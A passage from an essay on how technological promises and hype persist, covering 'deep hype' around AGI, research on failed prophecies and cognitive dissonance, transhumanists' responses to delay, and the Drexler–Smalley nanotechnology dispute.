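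Joly is more interested in how the hype cycle affects people who believe in it than in whether it is accurate. If every technology goes through a trough of disillusionment, nobody has to answer for the promises that came before, and nobody learns much from the ones that failed. Supporters can also treat a setback as good news by saying that disillusionment was due and that the slope of enlightenment comes next. But technologies that never recover go through a trough too. If they are as likely to disappoint people at first as technologies that do recover, then by Bayes' rule being in the trough is no evidence of a coming recovery.

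### Why broad promises last longer

Broad technological promises recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), which draws partly on van Lente and his colleagues. A broad promise, such as "a biotechnology revolution", can include insulin, gene therapy and new crops. It interests many kinds of people, and when one application fails, supporters can turn to another or change the name. A narrow promise, such as "cheap insulin from engineered bacteria", leaves them with few alternatives if it fails.

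A broad technological promise can last partly because it covers many applications. Suppose it covers ten, each with an independent 10% chance of success in the next decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A supporter of the whole field will therefore probably have a success to cite, while a supporter of any one application probably won't. But one application's success is only weak evidence for the others, and on average nine of the ten will have failed.

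Broad promises also escape testing in principle, according to Joly, because people test specific applications such as gene therapy or a particular crop. Still, when gene therapy ran into trouble, critics and even the American drug regulator began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

"Nanotechnology" shows how a broad label can outlive its original meaning. According to Joly, Drexler's word served from the late 1990s as a label for attracting resources to a wide range of research. Much of this research succeeded without bringing Drexler's assembler any closer.

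Broad promises are sometimes accurate. Electricity had a huge range of uses, and an accurate forecast of them in 1850 would have sounded like hype. AGI is a difficult case for the theory because a machine that could do any intellectual task would be even more general, so a vague promise may be an accurate description of it.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves uses AGI to introduce the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Ordinary hype, by contrast, is short-lived and depends on the feeling that an opportunity is about to close. Because deep hype sets no deadline, people are never quite disappointed, and investment and attention can continue. He also classes nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as deep hype.

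In his account, uncertainty keeps deep hype going. He distinguishes constitutive uncertainties, which concern the technology itself, from consequential ones, which concern its effects. The table lists all nine uncertainties and adds a judgement, which isn't his, of how far anyone can check the claims made under each.

| Class | Uncertainty | What is open | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
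| Constitutive | Conceptual | What counts as "general" intelligence | Only after agreeing on a definition |
| Constitutive | Application | What people would use it for | Yes, one use at a time |
| Constitutive | Temporal | When it will arrive | Yes, if the forecast has a date and a criterion |
| Constitutive | Value | How it would make money | Yes, from company accounts |
| Consequential | Governance | Who will control and regulate it | Partly, from laws and companies' conduct |
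| Consequential | Economic | Its effects on jobs, prices and inequality | Partly, after a delay |
| Consequential | Geopolitical | Whether it will give one country dominance | Mostly later |
| Consequential | Existential | Whether it will save humanity or destroy it | Hardly, in advance |
| Consequential | Ethical | What people may sacrifice now for a better future | No, since this depends on values |

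People fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that scientists and companies present as fact. He argues that venture capitalists benefit because they make money from companies whose value lies mainly in the future. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest private funding round any technology start-up had obtained, while researchers still disagreed about what AGI was.

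Fears can attract support, just as hopes can. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) treats the striking success of pessimistic stories about AI as part of the same subject as the promises that circulate in the media. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of extinction make technology leaders look like responsible guardians and distract people from present harms. This may describe some executives, but it is a poor account of Yudkowsky, who concluded in the early 2000s that AI was dangerous, when there was no AI industry of that kind to protect. A warning can also be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it.

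The claim that AGI promises can hardly be checked is the most testable part of the argument, and the essay itself includes some forecasts that can be used to test it. Belsunces Gonçalves lists several, with their dates, to show how much they vary. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that very powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would soon join the workforce.

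Some of these forecasts are vaguer than others. Altman's prediction about agents was easy to check and turned out to be right, since by late 2026 they were doing much of the programming at the leading AI companies. Legg's can be checked in two years. A single outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but it can count towards a forecaster's record if people agree on what AGI means. "A few thousand days" is much vaguer. If it means anything from two to five thousand, the forecast puts superintelligence between early 2030 and the middle of 2038. Amodei added "or much later", so the end of 2026 can't prove his forecast wrong.

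Many predictions about particular capabilities have also come due, and the machines usually did better than forecasters expected. Researchers could even test the claimed relationship between a model's size and its performance by predicting how well a larger model would do and then training it, though Belsunces Gonçalves treats that relationship mainly as something that made the AGI story more believable. According to press reports he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft once defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, which is an odd measure of intelligence but a verifiable one.

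The term "deep hype" fits AGI as a whole badly, but it fits some of the promises that people attach to it. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that AGI would allow people to leave their bodies and live indefinitely as uploads. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has spoken of colonising the galaxy. Nothing that happened between 2010 and 2026 could have refuted either promise. The term would work better for single promises than for entire technologies, because a believer can hold both a testable forecast and an untestable one, and treat the success of the first as support for the second.

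### True promises recruit too

The whole theory also applies to promises that came true. Membranes now produce most of the world's desalinated water, so the opportunity that engineers feared missing was real. In the late 1940s, French officials promised farmers that hybrid corn would modernise agriculture. They formed a coalition, arranged credit and high prices, and staged demonstrations at village contests. In the Joly and Le Renard study, this promise goes through the same kinds of steps as the promise of the breeder reactor. Within a few years, production far exceeded the planners' expectations.

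A sociologist who watched only how the two promises gathered support would have had trouble telling them apart. Support can still be evidence that a promise is true. If careful funders give true promises a 60% chance of a large budget and false ones a 30% chance, then by Bayes' rule, winning that budget doubles the odds that a promise is true. The theory gives reasons to think that true and false promises often have nearly equal chances of support, but none of these studies measured those chances.

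Disappointment is an equally poor guide. One of Brown and Michael's interviewees said that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death", but in 2017 American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness. The same interviewee wondered whether xenotransplantation might return one day with new people and better technology, and added "who knows". In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically modified pig kidney into a living patient. Critics at the time were right that these fields had badly overpromised on dates, but the underlying ideas were sound enough to revive.

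The natural reply is that the theory was not meant to sort true promises from false ones. Brown and Michael describe their aim as a change from "looking into the future to looking at the future". They study how people use forecasts and leave accuracy to others. This division of labour is reasonable and answers the objection for their own work.

Not everyone keeps to it. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI functions as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and that it is rooted in speculation and finance rather than scientific progress. Those are claims about machines, which an analysis of speeches, manifestos and funding rounds can't establish, and AI's progress since then has made them much harder to defend. Brown's remark that early biotechnology hopes rarely matched the results has a similar weakness, because scholars of hype tend to choose famous disappointments,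 and nobody knows the failure rate among all the promises they might have studied.

The theory helps an outsider decide what to ignore. A promise can produce more believers, a new institute, a large donation and a sense of urgency whether or not it is true. Failed experiments, working prototypes and forecasts with dates are more informative, because supporters have less control over how they turn out.

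### Three predictions about the futurists

Sociologists developed these ideas by studying companies and medicine. What should follow if the ideas also hold for small groups of transhumanists and AI researchers?

If the breeder reactor is a good model for futurist communities, members should revise a promise before they abandon it. As the date approaches or passes, they should move it back, widen the claim or describe the failed project as an early step. Broad expectations such as the Singularity should also outlast narrow ones, such as hopes for a particular programming language. Archives and interviews, including Jeffrey's with transhumanists, can show whether this happened. The model is a bad one if most members either kept the original date to the end or dropped the whole idea as soon as that date passed.

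Confidence should also vary with distance from the technical work. People who try to build a technology should be less sure of it than those who fund it, publicise it or plan their lives around it. They should also be quicker to expect the same problems in the next field. AI may be an exception. The certainty trough depends on close acquaintance revealing difficulties, but researchers inside AI laboratories in the 2020s often saw rapid progress before anyone else did. If they were consistently more confident than outsiders, and their forecasts were more accurate, then working closely on the technology gave them knowledge that outsiders lacked.

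Finally, van Lente's theory implies that requirements should outlive the expectations that produced them. An institute founded to prepare for a self-rewriting seed AI should continue research suited to such a machine for some years after neural networks become the leading approach, because its staff, donors and methods all depend on the earlier expectation. Researchers can test this with dated research plans and budgets. If these changed about as fast as the evidence did, the founding promise influenced the work much less than the theory implies.

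## Field studies and experiments on failed prophecy

A group that expects the world to end on a particular date is easier to study than the backers of the breeder reactor, whose disappointment was so gradual that nobody can name the day they should have given up. Once the predicted date passes, researchers can count who stays, who leaves and who seeks converts. Such a failed prophecy is an extreme version of the missed dates that futurists face.

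For decades, most discussion of failed prophecy started from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They claimed that, under certain conditions, believers become more convinced after a prophecy fails and try harder to persuade others. If the same applied to futurists, a community should become more confident and more vocal each time a predicted date passed without the event. The evidence for the book's claim is now much weaker than it once seemed, though some other findings about failed prophecy have held up better.

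### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Festinger's team joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. Martin, called Marian Keech in the book, sent her followers outside several times to meet saucers that never came. Early on the 21st she announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had refused most interviews now contacted reporters themselves.

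Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has given up a job for a prediction finds it painful to accept that the prediction was false. They can't recover the job or deny that the flood never came, but they can explain the failure away, and each new convert makes the explanation seem more reasonable. The psychologists expected belief and recruiting to increase only under five conditions:

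1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. The believer has acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
4. The believer faces undeniable evidence that it was wrong.
5. The believer has the support of fellow believers.

The last condition was meant to explain why some people gave up. Members who were alone when the prophecy failed were more likely to leave than those who were with Martin that night.

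### What the researchers' notes show

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan include a box of field notes that was sealed until recently. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared these notes with *When Prophecy Fails* and with flying-saucer magazines of the period, and concluded that the book's central claims were false.

The group had been recruiting long before the flood was due. In the spring of 1954 Martin received messages telling her to spread the news. Other messages instructed a follower, Lillian Laughead, to send copies to every flying-saucer club she could reach. Lillian's husband Charles, a physician, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed it, but *Roundhouse* magazine did in September and ran a sequel in October. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself wrote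 that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who came to the door. The book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after a first predicted rescue failed to happen, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for about an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of energetic recruiting.

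The notes also show how much the observers influenced the group. Martin's followers regarded Riecken, whom they called "Brother Henry", as a spiritual authority. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead's reply, that he had given up too much to let himself doubt, later served as evidence for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his faith had returned. Martin brightened, began writing and produced the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer had impressed members by inventing a dream in which a mysterious man rescued her from a flood.

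The revival was brief. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day found no leadership and no recruiting. The group dissolved. A sceptical reading of the book in Discover Magazine had noted that this happened within a few weeks. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

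Kelly's evidence is strongest where the psychologists' own notes contradict their book. It is weaker on what ordinary members came to believe, because most are known only by pseudonyms and Kelly has to infer that they lost faith partly from the absence of evidence that they kept believing. The notes also show more clearly that the psychologists interfered than that all three knew their conclusion was false.

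Some scholars think that recruiting was the wrong test. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) criticizes researchers for reducing the whole book to that one claim. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers after the failure. Kelly replies that only belief in the specific prophecy counts, because most of the group had believed in alien contact before they met Martin.

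Both sides have a point, because the prediction, the group or the wider worldview could have survived. Martin's prediction and group collapsed, but she kept her worldview for the rest of her life. Alien contact never implied a flood in Illinois, so the flood's absence was only weak evidence against alien contact. Similarly, a transhumanist can abandon a predicted date for nanotechnology, leave the Foresight Institute and still reasonably think molecular machines are possible.

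### Other groups, other dates

Other researchers looked for the same effect elsewhere and mostly failed to find it. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear attack. About 135 people entered fallout shelters, and 103 stayed underground for 42 days. In interviews afterwards, their faith still seemed firm, and they said God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. But they did not try to recruit others, despite many opportunities.

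Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons for the difference. Newspapers and pranksters had ridiculed Martin's followers, giving them more need to justify themselves, while the public largely left the Pentecostals alone. The Pentecostals were also a close community, so they already had the reassurance that converts would have provided. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The case is also a loose test of the theory, because members reread their recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack.

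The best-documented test took place in Missoula, Montana. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor who led a small Baha'i sect, announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. For *When the Bombs Drop* (1983), Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins joined the group openly about a month beforehand, waited with members in three shelters, and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months. They judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions. Members had built shelters at great expense, and some had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. He had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance.

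When the hour passed, people in the main shelter said almost nothing about it. A large party went out to dinner and made small talk. Jensen moved the date to 7 May, when the shelter was almost empty, and then to 22 or 23 May, which apparently nobody believed. At a meeting on 16 May he urged his followers to recruit as never before and brought a box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Attendance at the group's feasts fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 36 at that meeting and 11 in September, although some of the 80 had been friends and relatives rather than believers.

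In Missoula, the researchers found only four defectors after six months, and many of those who stopped attending still professed belief in Jensen. Outside Montana, nearly everyone gave up, including the whole Arkansas group. Balch and colleagues think communication explains much of the difference. The Pentecostals' shelters had an intercom, so their leaders could answer doubts immediately, whereas Jensen's followers were scattered across four states and heard his explanations late, by word of mouth. The Missoula members also had friendships and Baha'i teachings to rely on. This explanation fits the comparison, but three groups are too few to separate the effects of communication, friendship and doctrine.

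The Jehovah's Witnesses provide a longer record because they have announced several dates and continued after each one failed. Joseph Zygmunt reviewed their history in 1970, and Richard Singelenberg studied Dutch Witnesses after expectations for 1975 failed. According to Kelly's summary, both found that failure led to less recruiting. The movement still has millions of members today, so a drop in recruiting after a missed date need not be permanent.

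### Testing the theory with experiments

Psychologists who defend dissonance theory say it never depended on one group of flying-saucer believers. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026) point to thousands of later experiments and add that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify after a failure, or that any increase would last forever. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it doesn't explain Missoula, where the conditions seem to have held and conviction weakened within days.

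In 1975, Daniel Batson published the experiment that comes closest to a failed prophecy. He asked 50 girls in a church youth programme to declare publicly whether they believed that Jesus was the son of God, then gave them an invented article reporting evidence that he was not. Believers who accepted the article as true afterwards expressed stronger belief, while those who dismissed it did not. Festinger predicted this pattern, but only a minority of the believers accepted the article. Batson couldn't randomly assign believers to accept it, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers. He also measured the change in belief on the same occasion, so the experiment can't show whether the increase lasted.

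Most tests of dissonance have used a different method, induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. People who feel they chose to do this can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinion to match their words. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 people and including 3,822 in their main comparison. At a typical site, students who opposed higher tuition fees wrote arguments for them. Experimenters reminded some of these students that taking part was voluntary and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

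Students who received the reminder felt freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for those who didn't receive it. But the reminder made no significant difference to their opinions. Students who argued for the unwelcome policy ended up less opposed to it than those who wrote on a neutral topic, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. Dissonance might explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that people find some of their own arguments convincing.

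The original 1983 study reported a very large effect, with ten students in each group. The new study was large enough to detect an effect less than a tenth as big. Its critics replied that a rating of 4.4 is close to the middle of the scale, so even the instructed students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Another team reanalysed the data and found that students who wrote the unwelcome essay changed their opinions more if they felt freer.

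Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and that researchers had still counted the results as support for the theory. Another factor, such as strong views, could also explain the link between feeling free and changing one's mind. A student with strong views might both feel less free to write the essay and be harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved dissonance theory, but they show that one of its main experimental supports is unreliable and that most earlier studies of this kind used groups far too small to settle the matter.

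Neither experiment involved people who had arranged their lives around a date, but a study of Harold Camping's followers came closer. Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that believers would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered some of his followers either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, when the date would have passed. Nearly all preferred the $5. Most members of a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but set no date, were willing to wait for a few dollars more.

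If one of Camping's followers cared only about money, they would prefer $5 now to $500 later only if they saw less than a 1% chance of being around to spend the $500. Some may have chosen the $5 to display their faith, and the samples were small. Still, the offer provided a record of how confident people were before anyone knew the outcome. In Missoula, some people who had seemed to be firm believers insisted after the failure that they had always been sceptical, and a researcher without an earlier record might have believed them.

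Camping moved the date to 21 October, which also passed without incident, according to The Journalist's Resource. The following year he admitted he had been wrong to set dates.

### Whether groups usually survive

Even if failed prophecies rarely produce a burst of recruiting, groups may still usually survive them, as Melton (1985) argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*. He thought Festinger had mistaken one prediction for the foundation of a group's life. In his account, members also share wider beliefs, rituals and friendships, and they use these to recover when the prediction fails. They gather to encourage one another and commonly decide that the event did happen, but invisibly.

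His best example is the Millerites, perhaps 50,000 Americans who followed William Miller in expecting Christ's return in 1843 or 1844. After the last date, 22 October 1844, passed, Miller confessed his error. One of his followers, Hiram Edson, concluded instead that the date was correct but that it marked Christ's entry into the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven. People who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists, who supplied Augenblick's comparison group. In 1999 Lorne Dawson reviewed the research and also concluded that many groups survive.

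Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the conclusion that groups usually survive failed prophecy rests on survivorship bias, because groups that dissolved were less likely to be studied. Suppose that 100 groups suffer a failed prophecy and 80 of them dissolve. If scholars hear about 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the rest, they will know of 18 survivors and 8 groups that dissolved. The survival rate will appear to be 69% (18 of 26) when it is 20%.

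Kelly also finds that demise is the most common outcome even in the published case studies, although survivorship bias should have made those cases look better than average. Of the five cases that Melton used, two groups fell apart at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor, although his own source said that it no longer existed. Melton and Dawson also both counted Martin's group as a survivor.

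"Fatal" may still be too strong. Small groups often dissolve without any failed prophecy, and some local flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s lasted only months. To show that failed predictions caused these groups to dissolve, one would have to compare them with similar groups that never set a date. The result also depends on whether one counts surviving organisations or remaining members. Jensen's sect survived 1980 as an organisation but lost nearly everyone outside Montana.

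Kelly also found that groups do better when their prophecy rests on an authority many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when it rests on a leader's private revelation. A likely reason is that followers can keep trusting an accepted authority after the leader makes a mistake. Edson could say that Miller had misread scripture, but Martin's followers had no text to consult except the messages that had misled them.

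### Twenty dates and the excuses for them

*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) follows Jensen's sect through twenty failed predictions. Jensen made two of them, for a war in 1980 and a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. His deputy, Neal Chase, made the other eighteen in the 1990s, mostly for a nuclear bombing of New York.

The leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected, issuing new press releases and calling for more recruitment after each failure. Their followers gradually stopped preparing. They built shelters in 1980, but in 1986 they did almost nothing and went to work the next morning as usual. Before the comet arrived, they were already suggesting that God might only be testing them. From 1993 Jensen and Chase also made excuses in advance, and they switched to predicting smaller disasters. By then the group, which had fewer than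 a hundred members, was busy running an elected council under formal rules of procedure. A former officer of the council said of the dates that "they come and they go". Most members kept their faith in Jensen's mission after they stopped taking his predictions seriously.

People who forecast for a living make similar excuses. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He asked some of them in advance how much various outcomes would change their minds. When they were wrong, they changed their minds much less than they had said they would, and defended their original views. Some said they had been almost right. Anyone who had expected Canada to break up could point to the Quebec referendum of 1995, which the separatists lost by 50.6% to 49.4%. Others said only the timing was off.

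The table compares the two sets of excuses. The matches are loose, and the last column is a judgement rather than a finding of either study.

| Excuse from Jensen and Chase | Nearest excuse from Tetlock's experts | When it is a fair reply |
|---|---|---|
| They had miscalculated the date | Only the timing was off | The forecaster gave later dates real weight beforehand |
| Another event fulfilled the prophecy, such as the ordinary bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 | It almost happened | The forecaster said beforehand what would count as a near miss |
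| It was a human prediction, not a prophecy from God | Unlikely things sometimes happen | The forecaster stated the uncertainty beforehand |
| They had a duty to warn people | It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster had considered the cost of a false alarm |
| God granted a reprieve | An outside shock changed events | The forecast depended openly on that condition |
| The event happened spiritually | None | Never, because nothing could show otherwise |
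| God was testing the members' faith | None | Never, for the same reason |

An excuse for a wrong forecast can be true; the vote in Quebec, for example, really was close. Tetlock was suspicious because experts who had been right seldom said they had almost been wrong, although close calls must have helped them about as often as they hurt others. Experts who explained everything by one big idea made these excuses most often. Those who drew on many ideas revised their views more readily and forecast better.

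### What carries over to futurists

Scholars have often compared transhumanism with religion, but futurists rarely face a deadline as exact as 5:55 p.m. in Missoula. Most predicted a decade or gave a range of years, so no single day proved them wrong or forced them to explain the failure to a disappointed group. Festinger's third and fourth conditions, a clear prediction and undeniable failure, were therefore usually missing. Even if his theory were correct, it wouldn't predict a surge of belief among people whose forecast was for "the 2020s" as that decade gradually passed. *When Prophecy Fails* is a poor explanation for their persistence because its result is doubtful and didn't cover cases like theirs.

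A forecaster who states a range of dates at the start accepts that each decade without the predicted event will count against the forecast. This differs from the excuses that Jensen's followers learned to make in advance, although the two can look alike. Someone who says "it may be later" only as the date approaches makes a failed prediction less damaging without giving up anything in return.

Kelly's finding about authority may also apply to futurists, though he studied only religious groups. Futurists appealed to physics, biology and the history of computing, which remain sound when a forecaster is wrong. Proteins would still be molecular machines even if Drexler's dates had been far off. This should help a futurist community survive its mistakes, just as the Bible helped the Adventists. But outsiders can also find errors in public arguments, and experiments can produce new evidence. Someone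 waiting for an assembler can check what laboratories have built, instead of only reinterpreting a text as Edson had to.

Survivorship bias is probably a worse problem for research on futurists than on sects. When people left Jensen's group, researchers could ask them why, and they usually cited quarrels over doctrine or personalities rather than the failed date. Someone who loses interest in a mailing list stops posting without saying why. If 1,000 people join and 900 drift away, researchers who interview the remaining 100 will learn a lot about loyalty but very little about how the typical member responded to delay. Memoirs have the same defect, and are also subject to the faulty recollection that appeared in Missoula within weeks.

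Quiet departures can make a community look more convinced than before. In 2007 Yudkowsky called this the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs and used Martin's group as an example. Suppose five members are 90% confident and five are 40% confident, for an average of 65%. If the doubters leave, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. This doesn't require cognitive dissonance, so it could happen even though the story of Martin's group was wrong. The evidence from Missoula is mixed. Nearly everyone at the first meeting after the failure was a core member, but three of the four early defectors had been central figures too, and the people who stayed became less interested in the end of the world.

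Futurists probably also profess some beliefs without acting on them. Jensen's followers stopped building shelters long before they stopped calling him the promised one. A transhumanist might keep saying that uploading will arrive by 2045 while making no plans that depend on it. To learn whether an expectation survived, researchers should therefore look at cryonics contracts, donations and careers as well as at what people say. They should study leaders separately, since Jensen and Chase stayed enthusiastic about dates that their members ignored.

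Tetlock's experts are more like futurists than the other groups are. They argued in public from evidence, made many forecasts and often attached probabilities to them. Futurists' most common excuse is therefore likely to be that only the timing was off.

None of this research covers a group whose prediction largely came true, but late or with some details wrong. Scholars chose these sects to study failure, in some cases before the predicted date had passed. People who expected molecular assemblers by 2010 somewhat resemble the members of these sects, but those who expected very capable machines were at least partly right, so their belief today needs no special psychological explanation.

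## Interviews and archives: how transhumanists handled delay

Nobody has followed a group of transhumanists from their first predictions to the present, asking them each year what they still expected. Researchers have had to rely on interviews with people who stayed in the movement and on its old newsletters, blogs and mailing lists. These sources record many individual reactions to delayed technologies, some with dates, but they can't show how a typical believer reacted.

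### Jeffrey's interviews

For the dissertation *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey wrote to 26 people in or close to the movement and interviewed 14, including academics, activists, politicians, religious leaders and technologists. Most of the interviewees were white men in middle age or older, and many helped Jeffrey find others by recommending friends and colleagues. The Zoom interviews averaged about an hour and a half. Jeffrey also approached 27 scientists, technologists and philosophers outside the movement, and nine agreed to talk. Jeffrey reports 25 interviews in total, though the two groups add up to 23.

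Jeffrey, who isn't a transhumanist, followed the sociology of expectations in studying how visions of the future affect present decisions, and did not assess whether those visions were accurate. Jeffrey went through the transcripts three times, first labelling whatever topics came up, then looking for connections between them, and finally interpreting the patterns.

Interviewees gave their movement a very long history. One said that people had been transhumanists "since we invented fire", and transhumanist writers also claim the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and the alchemists as forerunners. Jeffrey objects that this attributes a modern programme to people who had never heard of it, and makes transhumanist aims look like something all humans naturally want. A long history is no evidence that these aims will soon be achieved, but it may make delay easier to bear, since forty years without an assembler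 seems short compared with five thousand years of wanting to live forever.

Most interviewees could agree on a short definition of transhumanism, but on little else. One pointed out that transhumanism has no theory of what is valuable, so a Christian, a libertarian and a socialist can each supply their own reason for enhancing people. Jeffrey argues that some of this flexibility helps people work together, but that too much leaves them with nothing specific to work on.

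Transhumanists were seriously divided over politics. An interviewee recalled that Russian transhumanists had split into supporters of Putin, opponents of Putin and anarchists, and that the two Italian organisations each considered the other fascist. Members of the World Transhumanist Association disagreed over whether governments should regulate new treatments and pay for them. In 2004 two of its leaders, James Hughes and Nick Bostrom, founded a separate think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, hoping for wider appeal. Friends of David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, urged him to keep the word "transhumanism" off the cover of a book he was writing in its defence.

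This complicates the idea that broad promises last longer than narrow ones. The hopes for longer lives and smarter machines lasted and spread well beyond the movement, but the broad label did little to help the organisations that used it.

Jeffrey concludes that transhumanist visions have attracted little money and had only a marginal influence on technology, because they are too distant and their supporters too divided. This is plausible for projects promoted as transhumanist, but much less so for the underlying technologies. Investors have put enormous sums into AI. Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Investors can fund one part of the vision without accepting the rest, or even knowing about it.

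The evidence on influence is also thin. Jeffrey takes the difficulty of recruiting outsiders as a sign that transhumanism hadn't reached their fields. But most who declined said they were too busy, and busy people turn down interviews about familiar subjects too.

Jeffrey contrasts "radical futures" with "mundane presents". An engineer who had put electronic implants into his own body, hoping to begin an age of cyborgs, was disappointed that so few people had followed. A science communicator who wanted medicine to slow ageing talked about metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that doctors already prescribe. People who work towards a distant goal need something to do in the meantime, and it is often quite ordinary.

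### Nanotechnology: a successful word and a missing machine

Drexler came to nanotechnology from an earlier futurist project that had stalled. As a student at MIT he worked for Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who had designed cities in orbit and thought the first would cost about $30 billion. Drexler wrote in 1977 that he probably wouldn't die on this planet. The project never got that money, and by the early 1980s he was mainly interested in machines made of molecules.

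Many of O'Neill's supporters made the same move. According to McCray's *California Dreamin'*, Drexler and Peterson first recruited for the Foresight Institute from the pro-space groups they already knew. James Bennett, a rocket entrepreneur who helped them, said they drew lessons from those groups and deliberately avoided building another mass movement. They therefore responded to one disappointment by choosing a new technology and organising differently, and don't seem to have become more sceptical of grand technologies in general.

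Foresight's most enthusiastic supporters were programmers in Silicon Valley. Peterson explained that they loved the idea of doing with atoms what they could already do with bits. John Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, backed the work partly because engineers would need software to design molecular machines. Since nobody could build the machines, supporters tested the designs on computers. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*, which covers chemistry and engineering, won a publishers' award for the best computer science book in 1992. The programmers' enthusiasm roughly fits the certainty trough, because they understood digital control well but had little experience of how hard molecules are to control in a laboratory.

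Meanwhile, mainstream scientists were learning to handle matter on the same scale. In 1990 two researchers at IBM reported that they had arranged individual xenon atoms to spell the company's name. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology programme, and other governments soon followed with billions of dollars. McCray recounts that the scientists and officials who planned the American programme largely ignored Drexler. They defined nanotechnology as work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres, which many chemists and materials scientists were already doing.

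Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, report that some scientists found such a broad label limiting as well as useful. By 2003, a leading citation index listed about 23,000 papers with a title word beginning with "nano". Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, points out that defining the field by size did little to make it exciting, so promoters still relied on remarkable dreams. She writes that the term began as "more of a dream than reality" and that people then tied it more closely to the present so that it could begin to deliver.

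The chemist Richard Smalley supported the national programme but thought assemblers were impossible. His opinion carried weight because he had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine placing one atom would also have to control the atoms around it, because they all take part in the reaction. It would need several "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space because they would also be made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

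Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes join molecules accurately without gripping every atom, he said, and a machine could do something similar by bringing reactive molecules together in the right position. In their last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley asked what chemistry the machine would use. He said enzymes generally work in water and can't make steel or crystals of silicon, while a machine without enzymes or water would need some other way to steer reactions. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would steer them. Smalley doubted that pushing molecules together was enough, and accused him of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

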